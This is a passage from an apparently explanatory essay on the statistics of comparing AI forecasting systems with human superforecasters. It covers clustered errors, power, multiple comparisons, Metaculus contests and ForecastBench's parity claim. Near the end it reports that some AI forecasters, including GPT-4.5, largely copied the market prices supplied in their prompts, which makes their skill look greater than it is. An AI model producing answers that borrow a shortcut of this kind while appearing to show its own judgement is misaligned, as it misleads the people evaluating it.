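A standard error based on one answer per question already includes this variation, which adds to the spread between questions. Averaging several answers to each question reduces the standard error, but researchers disagree about how much this helps. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran each of 16 models five times on 99 programming problems. About 80% of the time, a model passed a problem on all five runs or failed it on all five. For the median model, unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by at most 14%. Wang, by contrast,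 found that variation between answers usually matters more than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, the gap between two typical models in a paired comparison must be about 8 points to be significant with one answer per question, but only 2 to 4 points with many.

The two findings are compatible. Zhou and colleagues studied one model's score, which depends heavily on how hard the problems are, while Wang studied differences between two models on the same questions. Using the same questions removes most of the effect of difficulty, and much of the remaining variation is randomness in the answers. A comparison with experts probably falls in between, because the questions that are hard for a person and for a model overlap less than those that are hard for two models. Also, only the AI can be tested repeatedly on the same question, because an expert will remember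 it.

Lowering the temperature isn't a good substitute for averaging runs. Miller imagines a true-or-false test on which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At temperature zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so it always gets a question right if its chance was 60% and always gets it wrong if its chance was 40%. The variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and further runs can't reduce it. At the normal temperature, a single run also has a total variance of 1/4, but averaging many runs brings that down toward 1/12.

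### Questions that come in groups

Ten questions about the same patient provide less information than ten questions about different patients. If an AI misreads the patient's history, it may get all ten wrong. Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

When questions come in groups, the variance is larger than it would be with independent questions by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, called the design effect, where m is the number of questions in each group and ρ is the correlation between results on two questions from the same group. With 20 groups of five questions and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. The standard error is then about 1.5 times larger (√2.2), and the 100 questions give about as much precision as 45 independent ones.

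The correlation varies widely between tests. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) found a correlation of about 0.74 for school maths problems generated from templates, which keep the story the same but change the names and numbers. A model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when Qiu drew ten problems from each of ten templates. For software tasks from the same code repository, the correlation was only about 0.04.

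Many forecasting items fall into groups. The AIA Forecaster's first backtest had 498 items from 200 questions, or about 2.5 dates per question. If scores for the same question at different dates have a correlation of 0.8 (an invented figure), the design effect is about 2.2. The two-sided interval for the AI's lead over the superforecasters, from −0.001 to 0.008 if the items were independent, would widen to about −0.0035 to 0.010, which would still be enough for non-inferiority with a margin of 0.005. Scores on different questions can also be correlated, since one market crash could decide dozens of questions about share prices.

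Researchers can account for groups with clustered standard errors. The method adds to the ordinary variance a term for every pair of questions in the same group. If sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two such questions and s̄ is the overall average, the clustered variance is:

(ordinary standard error)² + (1/n²) × sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

The sum covers every ordered pair of different questions within each group. When results in a group tend to be above or below average together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. For a comparison with experts, each s should be the difference between the AI's and the experts' scores on the same question. Miller tried the method on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, and the standard error for a model's score rose from 0.44 to 1.34.

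### Resampling, and what to do with a small test

The bootstrap calculates a confidence interval without a formula for the standard error. For a test of 100 questions, a computer draws 100 questions at random from the results, allowing repeats, and recalculates the AI's lead. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the leads form the interval. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages on large tests, but it is useful for measures with no convenient formula, such as a lead over the experts' median forecast.

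Researchers should resample whatever the claim generalises over. If the claim is about new questions, they should resample whole questions, keeping the AI's and the experts' answers to each question together. If the questions come in groups, they should resample whole groups. If the claim is also about other experts, they should resample experts as well.

Researchers shouldn't treat repeated runs as new questions. Zhou and colleagues had 495 results for each model, from five runs on 99 problems. Analysing these results as independent gave intervals about half as wide as they should have been for a claim about new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for a claim about those 99 problems alone.

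The bootstrap doesn't work well with few groups or few experts, because it can only resample the groups and experts already in the data. When Qiu's test had ten templates, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so 85% of the time. With software tasks from two repositories they did so 53% of the time, and with one repository they never did. Qiu suggests estimating the correlation from earlier results on similar questions and using it to widen the interval.

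Formulas can fail on small tests too. Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 assumes that scores from repeated tests would follow a bell curve, which is nearly true for large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of tests and found that 95% intervals from 100 questions contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The problem is most obvious when a score is at or near 0% or 100%. If an AI gets 20 out of 20 questions right, the formula gives a standard error of √(1 × 0/20) = 0, as if the AI could never make a mistake. The bootstrap gives the same answer, since every resampled test also has a perfect score.

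For a single score, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, a formula designed for proportions, or a Bayesian interval with a flat prior. For a score of 20 out of 20, both intervals run from about 84% to 100%. For paired comparisons on small tests, they recommend a Bayesian model that allows for the correlation between the two sides' scores.

In a paired test, the number of questions that count can be much smaller than the total. The AI and the panel in the invented test disagreed on only 22 of the 100 questions, and the AI won 14 of those. The normal approximation gives a p-value of 0.20. An exact calculation, which asks how often 22 coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 14 to 8, gives 0.29. (Exact tests of this kind tend to be slightly too cautious.)

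The interval should also be wider when there are few experts, even if there are plenty of questions. The standard error of 3.9 points for 1,000 questions and five experts assumes that the researchers knew how much experts vary. If they had to estimate that from the same five people, they should multiply the standard error by about 2.5 instead of 1.96, and the 95% interval would extend 9.7 points on either side of the AI's lead instead of 7.7.

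## How many questions and experts are enough

Researchers can estimate most of this variation before running a test and use the estimate to decide how large the test should be. The test needs enough power, which is the probability of detecting a true difference of a given size. Even with a paired analysis, the invented test of 100 questions had only about a one in four chance of detecting a true lead of 6 points.

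### Calculating the number of questions

By convention, researchers aim for 80% power and call a result significant at the 5% level. Let d be the true difference they want to detect, σ the standard deviation of the paired difference from one question to the next, and n the number of questions. The standard error is then σ/√n. The observed difference has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, and in one test in five chance will put it more than 0.84 standard errors below its true value. For four tests in five to succeed, the true difference therefore has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero. Setting d equal to 2.80 × σ/√n and solving for n gives:

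n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/d²

The 1.96 comes from the error rate and the 0.84 from the power. For 90% power, 1.28 replaces 0.84 and the test needs about a third more questions. The same equation gives the minimum detectable difference, 2.80 × σ/√n, which is the smallest true difference that a test of a given size would detect with 80% power.

In an earlier round of ForecastBench, the best AI model trailed the superforecasters by about 0.017 in Brier score, according to a summary by Mentat. If σ is 0.15, detecting a gap of that size takes 7.85 × 0.15²/0.017², or about 610 questions. If the questions come in groups with a design effect of 2.2, it takes about 1,340 questions.

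The σ of 0.15 is an assumption, and the number of questions needed grows with its square. The AIA Forecaster's p-value of 0.152 implies a σ of only about 0.053 (if the test was two-sided), presumably because its forecasts were usually close to the superforecasters'. With that σ, fewer than 80 independent questions would be enough to detect a gap of 0.017. But the AIA Forecaster's lead was only 0.0034, which would take about 1,900 independent questions to detect, nearly four times as many as the first backtest had. Researchers should estimate σ from a pilot or an earlier study of similar forecasters. They should choose a d that would matter to somebody, because a d copied from an earlier result may be mostly luck.

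With σ at 0.15, the smallest gap that Schoenegger and colleagues could reliably detect with 31 questions was about 0.075. For the AIA Forecaster's live test on 64 markets, it was about 0.053, almost five times the lead the test found.

Expert forecasting studies are often small because experts are expensive. A press report reposted in Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025) puts the cost of top forecasters at up to tens of thousands of dollars per question. At $10,000 each, 610 questions would cost about $6 million.

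### Accuracy, and the price of small differences

Suppose an AI gets 85% of questions right, the experts get 80%, and exactly one side is right on 20% of questions. Then the AI alone is right on 12.5% and the experts alone on 7.5%. The paired difference is +1, −1 or 0 on each question, so its variance is the share of disagreements minus the square of the average difference, or 0.20 − 0.05² = 0.1975. The formula gives 7.85 × 0.1975/0.05², or about 620 questions.

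If the AI and the experts made unrelated mistakes, they would disagree on 29% of questions, and the test would need about 900 questions. If they disagreed on only 10%, about 310 would be enough. Researchers therefore can't calculate how many questions a test needs from the two expected scores alone.

Because d is squared too, halving the difference quadruples the number of questions:

| Brier gap (σ = 0.15) | Questions | Accuracy gap (20% disagreement) | Questions |
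|---|---|---|---|
| 0.034 | 150 | 10 points | 150 |
| 0.017 | 610 | 5 points | 620 |
| 0.0085 | 2,440 | 2.5 points | 2,500 |

As AI systems get closer to experts, it gets much harder to tell who is ahead. A hundred questions were plenty when the AI was far behind. Showing that the two are equivalent can take even more questions than showing which is better. With an equivalence margin of 2 points and 20% disagreement, researchers would need about 5,300 questions even if the two sides were exactly equal.

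These figures cover only questions. If the claim is about experts in general, and experts' true accuracy has a standard deviation of 8 points, detecting a 5-point lead takes roughly 53 experts with 1,000 questions, or 29 with 2,000. With fewer than about 20 experts, no number of questions would be enough.

### Why weak studies exaggerate

A study with low power usually misses a real difference. When it does find one, its estimate of the difference tends to be much too large.

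If the AI with a true lead of 5 points answers 100 questions instead of 620, the standard error is 4.4 points, so its measured lead has to reach 8.7 points to be significant. About one test in five will produce a lead that large, and each of those will overstate the true lead by at least 3.7 points. The significant leads will average about 11 points, more than twice the true lead. With 620 questions, they average 5.6 points.

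The problem gets worse as the true difference shrinks. If the AI is only 1 point better, about 6% of 100-question tests will produce a significant difference, and in about a quarter of those the experts will appear to be ahead.

The exaggeration can happen without anyone cheating. It comes from selecting results for being significant, so it disappears if researchers publish every result and readers look at all of them, but readers mostly hear about the significant ones. When a small study reports a surprisingly large difference in either direction, the true difference is probably smaller, and a follow-up study planned around the reported figure will be too small.

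### Metaculus's professionals against the best bots

Since the third quarter of 2024, Metaculus has held six contests between AI bots and professional forecasters, whom it calls Pros. The spring 2026 report, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), describes the method best.

That season, 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Ten Pros answered 99 of the same questions, which Metaculus drew mostly at random from each week's list. Of those 99, 63 were yes-or-no questions, 27 asked for a number and 9 had several options. The Pros had three days for each question, and the bots forecast in the last hour and a half of that period, without access to the Pros' forecasts. The Pros could see and discuss one another's forecasts, so they worked as a team rather than as ten separate forecasters. They may also have used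 AI. Metaculus mentioned better AI tools as a possible reason for the Pros' improvement in 2025, although the Pros it asked gave more credit to practice as a team.

Metaculus combines each side's forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions, and compares the two teams with a head-to-head score:

100 × ln(bot team's probability/Pro team's probability)

Both probabilities are for what actually happened, and a negative score means the Pros did better. If the bots give an event 60% and the Pros give it 70%, the bots score −15 if it happens and +29 if it doesn't. An average of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, in relative terms, and an average of −1.25 means about 1% less.

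Metaculus chose the bot team by ranking the bots only on questions the Pros had not answered and taking the ten with the highest total peer scores. Choosing the ten best on the shared questions would have selected partly for luck on those questions and made the team look better than it was. Metaculus compares its procedure to a qualifying tournament, since the Pros also earned their places with earlier results.

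Ranking by total score favours bots that answer nearly everything. FutureSearch's bot had an average score good enough for the top five, but it answered only 51 questions and finished 41st. Hobbyists made seven of the ten best bots in spring 2026, so companies that didn't enter may have stronger systems.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
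| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | −6.5 to 6.0 (derived) |

The summer interval comes from the p-value Wilson reports. A two-sided p-value of 0.935 means the score was 0.082 standard errors from zero. The standard error was therefore about 0.26/0.082 = 3.2 points, and the interval extends 1.96 times that on either side of the score. Wilson also gives a p-value of 0.784 for the change since spring, which implies a similar standard error of 3.1 points for the summer score.

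### From a clear lead to a close contest

The bots' score fell from −8.9 to −20.0 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but this is weak evidence that AI was falling behind (p ≈ 0.09). All four early intervals include −15, and Metaculus pointed out that the bots' true score might have been −15 throughout. Each season's score has a standard error of about 5 points, so a change between two seasons would have to be about 20 points to be detected reliably.

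The next change was nearly that large. Between Q2 2025 (93 questions) and spring 2026 (99), the score rose by 18.8 points, about four standard errors, so chance is a very poor explanation. A different mix of questions isn't a good explanation either. The spring contest had fewer questions with several options, where the bots did worst in 2025 (−32.9), but with the spring mix their 2025 score would still have been about −18.7.

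The spring contest was also a more sensitive test, despite having almost the same number of questions. The standard deviation of the score across questions fell from about 42 points to 18, probably because the two teams' forecasts were more similar. This reduced the minimum detectable difference from about 12 points to 5.

In summer it went back up to about 9 points. The summer score is closer to zero than the spring score, but it is weaker evidence of parity, because its interval is wider in both directions. (The p-values also look further apart than they are. The 0.247 that Metaculus published in spring is one-sided, and the two-sided equivalent is about 0.49.)

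If the two 2026 scores measure the same gap, combining them gives about −1.0, with an interval from −4.1 to 2.1. So a team of the best bots is now probably somewhere between about 4 points behind the Pros and 2 points ahead. This supports the claim that the teams are close, but it doesn't show whether the bots have overtaken the Pros. It would also support non-inferiority with a margin of 5 points, but nobody announced such a margin beforehand. Metaculus warned in its spring report that readers shouldn't confuse the result with a tie.

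More seasons of the same size won't settle who is ahead if the gap is really this small. To detect a true deficit of 1.25 points with 80% power, Metaculus would need about 1,660 questions, or seventeen contests the size of the one in spring. To detect a gap of 0.26 points, it would need more than a thousand times as many questions as it asked in summer.

*AI forecasting in 2026*, published before the summer result, notes that the Pro team has beaten the bot team in every comparison. The Pros have now won all six. If the teams were equal, one side would win all six about 3% of the time, but four of the Pros' wins were against much older bots. If the teams had been equal in 2026, the Pros would still have won both seasons one time in four.

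The spring data contain a better argument for the Pros, who outscored the bots on 64% of the questions. Two equally matched teams would produce a split that uneven only about 1% of the time. The average scores were nearly level because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. I'd give the average more weight, since it was the main measure from the start and being badly wrong should count against a forecaster. Someone who cares only about which side is usually closer to the truth could reasonably prefer the Pros.

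A claim about the best bot is different from a claim about the best ten combined. In spring, the top bot scored −4.51 on its own against the Pro team. Metaculus also ranked individuals on the shared questions:

- In Q2 2025, all ten Pros finished ahead of every bot.
- In spring 2026, nine of the ten did.
- In summer 2026, four of the ten did, and Pros took six of the top ten places.

The direction of the difference is clear, but the exact rankings are uncertain. The spring winner averaged 25.3 points per question (interval 18.9 to 31.7), and the best-placed bot averaged 20.5 (interval 14.4 to 26.5). Another bot, Preseen-Chestnut, averaged 23.2 on the 71 questions it answered and would have placed fifth instead of fifteenth in a ranking by average.

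Adding bots to the team helps only up to a point. In spring, teams of two to ten bots did better than the top bot alone, but much larger teams did worse. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Someone could therefore use the same season's results to report either a clear win for humans or a near tie, depending on which bots they included.

### What a place in the Metaculus Cup is worth

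Much of the publicity about AI forecasting comes from another contest, the Metaculus Cup, which is open to everyone and has about fifty questions a season. In summer 2025, a bot from the start-up Mantic came eighth out of 549, the first time a bot had reached the top ten. Ben Wilson of Metaculus advised treating the result with some skepticism, according to a report that Guild of Scientific Troubadours reposted. In spring 2026, humans took the first two places and a bot from the start-up Preseen came third.

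Bots did better still in the summer 2026 Cup. On 20 August, with the season still running, they held five of the top ten places. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, shows the top five at that point:

| Place | Forecaster | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | laertes (bot) | 660.6 |
| 2 | benshindel | 620.6 |
| 3 | Hippopotamus_bartholomeus | 587.6 |
| 4 | cassi (bot) | 556.7 |
| 5 | manticAI (bot) | 533.0 |

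The leading bot was 40 points ahead of the leading human. In the spring contest, the difference between the two teams' scores had a standard deviation of 18 points per question. With the same variation, the difference between two equally good forecasters over fifty questions would have a standard deviation of 18 × √50, or about 130 points, and one of them would finish at least 40 points ahead about three times in four. Even the gap between first and fifth place, 128 points, is about one standard deviation. The true uncertainty is probably larger, since individuals' forecasts tend to differ more than those of teams.

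On the same assumption, a bot that is truly 2 points per question worse than a human will still finish ahead of that human in about 22% of Cups. Telling the two apart with 80% power would take about 650 questions, or thirteen Cups. A single Cup could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 7 points per question, which adds up to 360 points over the season, more than half the leader's total.

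Having several bots in the contest also makes it more likely that one of them does well. If twenty forecasters are equally good and five of them are bots, at least one bot will finish in the top three about 60% of the time. So readers need to know where the other bots placed to interpret a headline about the best one.

Places in the standings do depend partly on skill. Alexander's July 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, compared the spring top ten with the summer standings so far. Four forecasters, two humans and two bots, were in the top ten both times. If all 54 people and bots who forecast regularly in spring had returned and been equally skilled, luck would have put about two of the spring top ten there again. But Preseen-Chestnut had dropped to 40th.

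A large number of entrants can make a rank sound better than it is, because most people who enter the Cup answer few questions and can be beaten largely by answering more. One of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd out of 1,130 in spring 2026, in the top 3%. It also came 33rd among the 54 forecasters who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, below the middle. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives similar figures for summer 2025, when a Metaculus bot came 37th out of 551 entrants and 37th out of 51 regulars.

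### The case that AI has caught up

People who think AI has caught up don't rely on a single Cup. In July, Scott Alexander combined several kinds of evidence on Astral Codex Ten. He took Metaculus's ratings of ordinary language models and extended the trend to July. He then added nine months of progress to account for the software that specialised forecasters build around a model, an estimate that also appears in Metaculus's *FutureEval*. This put the best bots at about 31 and the Pros at 36, with parity about six months away. He noted that the nine-month estimate was old and that several people in the field thought it too low.

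Alexander reported that some top human forecasters were no longer confident of beating the bots, and that a start-up founder's AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. He concluded that the best humans and the best bots were too close to tell apart, and guessed that bots were very slightly better in finance and humans very slightly better elsewhere. By November, he was making the stronger claim that AI equals or beats top humans on traditional questions, citing the Cup and ForecastBench.

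De Neufville also changed his mind. In 2025 he wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but a year later he thought they were close, mainly because they can do so much more research. He writes that in half an hour a model can do work that would take him a week. For one Cup question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. De Neufville works with Preseen, which gives him a reason to be impressed, but he concedes that the Cup results are more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests.

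The Cup, ForecastBench and the Pro contests are stronger evidence together than separately, because they have different weaknesses and all suggest that the best AI forecasters are now near the top human level. Luck is unlikely to explain all three results, especially after the large and clearly significant improvement since 2025. The trading profits add less. They show that an AI can beat the prices on some markets, but a skilled person might beat them too, and founders whose bots lost money have less reason to talk about it.

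There is much less evidence that AI equals or outperforms human experts than that it comes near them. Alexander is right that luck plays a large part in any Cup, but that doesn't show that the two sides are equal. The Pro contests are the most careful direct comparison, and their 2026 results are consistent with a small lead for either side.

Metaculus could narrow the interval to about 2 points on either side with about 320 questions, if the scores vary no more than they did in spring. Asking that many would take a little over three seasons, and the bots will have changed by then. Most of the best bots in spring 2026 used GPT-5.4, which OpenAI has since replaced more than once. A result that pools a year of contests would describe the average of several generations of AI, including some that were already obsolete.

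## Leaderboards, many comparisons and old human scores

When many bots enter a contest, one of them is likely to do well through luck. The problem is worse on a public leaderboard, which may have hundreds of entries and new results every night. The claim that AI has caught up with superforecasters depends heavily on one such leaderboard, ForecastBench, where the human scores also date from 2024.

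### What 20 tests do to a 5% error rate

A significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false positive when there is no real difference. Someone who runs 20 independent tests under that condition has a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, chance of at least one false positive. Statisticians call this the problem of multiple comparisons.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a p-value has to be below 0.05/20 = 0.0025, which keeps the chance of even one false positive at 5% or less. The stricter threshold also reduces power, so a test with an 80% chance of detecting a difference at 0.05 has only about a 41% chance at 0.0025.

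The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. With m tests, compare the p-value in place i with 0.05 × i/m.
3. Find the last p-value that is no higher than its threshold, and declare that result and all the ones above it in the list significant.

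Suppose researchers test five AI systems against the same experts.

| System | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.022 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.028 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| D | 0.045 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| E | 0.400 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Without a correction, four of the differences are significant. With the Bonferroni correction, only A is significant. With Benjamini-Hochberg, A, B and C are significant. B misses its own threshold but still counts because C, which is further down the list, meets its threshold.

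The thresholds come from a simple estimate. If none of the five differences were real, about 5 × 0.028 = 0.14 of the p-values would be as low as C's by chance. Three of them are that low, so the share of false positives among those three is at most about 0.14/3, or 4.7%. (The guarantee holds for independent tests and for many kinds of positively correlated ones.)

Both corrections guard against false claims of a difference. They don't help when somebody claims parity because a difference was not significant, since a stricter threshold makes more systems look equal to the experts. Suppose ten AI systems are all worse than the experts, each by an amount that its test would detect 80% of the time. If the tests are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one system's test will miss the difference, and its developer can then call the system "indistinguishable" from the experts.

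### Why the top entry looks better than it is

The top entry on a leaderboard usually owes its place partly to luck. If 100 entries are equally good and their errors are independent, the best score will on average be 2.5 standard errors above their true score. In the invented test of 100 questions, the experts got 74 right, with a standard error of 4.4 points. If 100 AI systems with a true accuracy of 74% each took a test like that, the top one would score about 85%.

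When entries answer the same questions, their errors are partly correlated, which reduces the effect. With a correlation of 0.5, the best of 100 would score about 1.8 standard errors too high.

Real entries also differ in skill, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. Let τ be the standard deviation of the entries' true skill and s the standard error of each score. The best estimate of an entry's true lead over the average entry is then roughly:

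observed lead × τ²/(τ² + s²)

If τ and s are equal, the lead will shrink by about half on new questions. The simplest remedy is to choose the winner on one set of questions and measure its lead on another, as Metaculus does with its team of bots.

A developer can also create this problem alone by trying many prompts and reporting the best result. In the first results from *ForecastBench*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet took four of the top eight AI places. Its Brier scores ranged from 0.122 to 0.136, depending on the prompt and the information it received.

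Choosing among scores and groups of questions has the same effect. A researcher with three prompts, two scores and four groups of questions has 24 comparisons to pick from, and 24 independent tests at the 5% significance level would have a 71% chance of producing at least one false positive. Real comparisons overlap, so the true figure is lower, but readers can't estimate it unless the researcher discloses everything they tried. Naming one main comparison in advance avoids the problem.

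### Waiting for the AI to pass the experts

Checking the results repeatedly also raises the false positive rate. Suppose an AI is exactly as good as the experts, and researchers test for a difference at the 5% level each time another tenth of the questions resolves. They have about a 19% chance of finding a significant difference in at least one of the ten checks. If they plan the ten checks in advance, they can keep that chance to 5% by requiring a p-value below about 0.011 at each check.

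An AI often makes headlines just by being ahead. An AI that is no better than the experts will lead in at least one of those ten checks 82% of the time. So someone who checks a leaderboard every night and announces the first time an AI passes the human score will probably announce a lead even if the AI is no better than the experts and soon falls back.

In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard for new entries. By 13 April three of them had dropped below, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, attributed the brief lead to noise in a small sample.

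That explanation is plausible. An entry joins the preliminary leaderboard about ten days after it submits its forecasts, once at least 225 questions have resolved. Those questions all cover the week or so after submission, so many of them may depend on the same events.

By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on that leaderboard. This is stronger evidence than one entry, but much weaker than 17 independent results, because all the entries are compared with the same human score. If the superforecasters were unlucky with their questions in 2024, every AI looks better by comparison.

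Some forecasters expected an AI to beat the human score by luck. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a respondent to a survey about when AI would beat that score: "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance."

### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute releases 500 new questions about future events every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from templates. One was whether the Philippines would have more riots over a 30-day period than its recent average. Forecasters answer each dataset question with up to eight probabilities, for dates from a week to ten years ahead.

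The other half are market questions, which the institute takes from four forecasting platforms. One was whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. Entrants to the main leaderboard, called the tournament leaderboard, also receive the market's own probability from ten days before forecasts are due. (Some of the platforms collect forecasts without any trading, but "market price" is a convenient name for all of these probabilities.)

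The human scores come from a single round, with forecasts due on 21 July 2024. According to *ForecastBench*, the 39 superforecasters had nine days to forecast, and each began by answering 20 questions alone. About halfway through, they could see one another's forecasts and reasons, discuss them, and answer further questions.

New AI systems have entered ever since. The Forecasting Research Institute's open call for entries, *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, says that entries join the tournament leaderboard after 50 days. The delay gives the scores time to settle, though not completely. The institute found that about 70% of the entries in the top quarter for market questions at 50 days stay there.

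### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

Today's AI systems and the superforecasters have answered no questions in common, the institute confirmed to Hatch, according to the Good Judgment article *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*. The benchmark therefore compares them using a statistical adjustment for how hard each question was. Epoch AI says the benchmark "directly compares" AI with human forecasters, but this is true only of the models in the 2024 round.

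For market questions, the institute takes the forecaster's Brier score and subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. If the price was 0.7, a forecaster said 0.8 and the event happened, the adjusted score is 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05. A negative score means the forecaster did better than the market.

Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute fits a model to all the scores at once:

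score = forecaster's skill + question's difficulty + error

The model relies on forecasters whose questions overlap. Suppose the superforecasters beat an older AI by 0.04 in 2024, and a newer AI beats that older AI by 0.05 in 2026. The model would put the newer AI 0.01 ahead of the superforecasters, although the two never answered the same question.

That inference assumes that the older AI forecasts as well in 2026 as it did in 2024, but it may do worse because its knowledge is now two years further out of date. If its score has worsened by 0.02, the newer AI is really 0.01 worse than the superforecasters. To limit this error, the institute stops using a model to estimate difficulty once that model's training data is more than a year old. It therefore has to connect 2024 to 2026 through several models, and each additional link adds uncertainty. Bastani and colleagues acknowledged that even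 in 2025 the comparison between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters was "fully extrapolated through intermediate models".

The adjustment is still much better than comparing raw scores. In the institute's simulations, rankings based on adjusted scores had a correlation of 0.91 with the true rankings, compared with 0.64 for ordinary Brier scores. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous author, reports these figures in a reanalysis in *The Copier Line* and also checked the market adjustment for bias. Forecasters tend to do better relative to the market on questions where the price is close to 50%, so answering many such questions could make a forecaster's adjusted score look too good. Correcting for this changed the superforecasters' score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

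### The parity announcement

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had "likely reached parity" with superforecasters. It gave these one-sided p-values, for which the null hypothesis is that the AI and the superforecasters are equally accurate:

- Cassi AI: 0.41
- xAI's two entries: 0.16 and 0.15
- Google DeepMind: 0.14

The institute doesn't specify which test it used. If it tested whether superforecasters are better, Cassi's system was about 0.2 standard errors behind them and the others were about one behind. The 95% interval for Google DeepMind's entry would then run from about three standard errors behind to just under one ahead. The institute set no margin within which scores would count as equivalent, so it did not test for equivalence.

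The institute also reported that Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, the first time it had seen an AI do so. An anonymous entry had also ranked above them.

The institute cautioned that the human scores were old, that the results may change as more questions resolve, and that many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially. It concluded that the evidence was more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. Alexander cited the announcement in November to support a stronger claim.

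### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment replied a week after the announcement. The company has a commercial interest in the question because it owns the "Superforecaster" trademark and is building its own AI forecasting tools. But many of its objections are easy to check, and the institute had already disclosed some of the problems.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* mainly objects that AI systems keep improving while the human score still dates from 2024. The company also argues that the superforecasters worked largely alone and had little chance to update their forecasts, although discussion and updating are essential to their normal work. This is partly wrong, because the 2024 round included a group stage. But that stage lasted only a few days, and nobody could update a forecast after the deadline.

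Good Judgment adds that a basic client assignment uses at least 16 superforecasters per question, twice the average in 2024. More forecasters would have helped a little. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, going from 8 to 16 reduces the error variance of their average by about 8%.

Another objection is that forecasters can answer some market questions largely from sports and climate data, although these questions are meant to test judgement. The institute's examples include whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Developers also now know the templates for dataset questions and can design their systems around them, whereas the superforecasters were seeing them for the first time.

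Good Judgment also suspects that some AI systems copy the market price. The institute documented such copying by GPT-4.5 in 2025 (Bastani et al.). The model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times backtest of AI forecasts of US interest rate decisions. The AI did about as well as the market, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. The US central bank normally makes eight such decisions a year, so a test starting in November 2024 could have included only about 14.

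### The market price as a baseline

Dominus examined the copying problem by comparing every entry with the market price. A forecaster who repeats the price on the due date gets an adjusted score of zero, so any score below zero suggests that the forecaster added something beyond the price. This baseline takes no extra work and exists for every market question. It doesn't show how an AI compares with experts, since the AI could match the experts while both did worse than the market.

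The reanalysis covered 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions each, as of 11 August 2026. They were not 527 separate AI systems, because many were the same model with a different prompt, and one was the superforecasters' median. Dominus estimated each entry's interval by resampling its questions 2,000 times, then applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure:

- 442 entries were significantly worse than the market.
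- No entry was significantly better.

An entry would have needed a p-value below 0.05/527, or about 0.0001, to count as significantly better on its own. The lowest p-value was 0.004, for Cassi's system. With 2,000 resamples, no nonzero p-value could have been as low as 0.0001, but 0.004 is so far above the threshold that more resamples would hardly have mattered.

Dominus describes the baseline as the price that forecasters were shown, but the scores use the price on the due date, which was ten days newer and more accurate. On 3,175 resolved questions, the newer price had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843. Of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard, 239 scored no better than the newer price and 204 no better than the older one. The newer price is a reasonable baseline for systems that can search the web, but a harsh one for models given only the older price.

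By either standard, most entries would have done better by repeating the price. The institute ran its own models on the same questions with and without the price. On the Brier Index, where always answering 50% scores 50, they typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the older price exactly would have scored 70.9.

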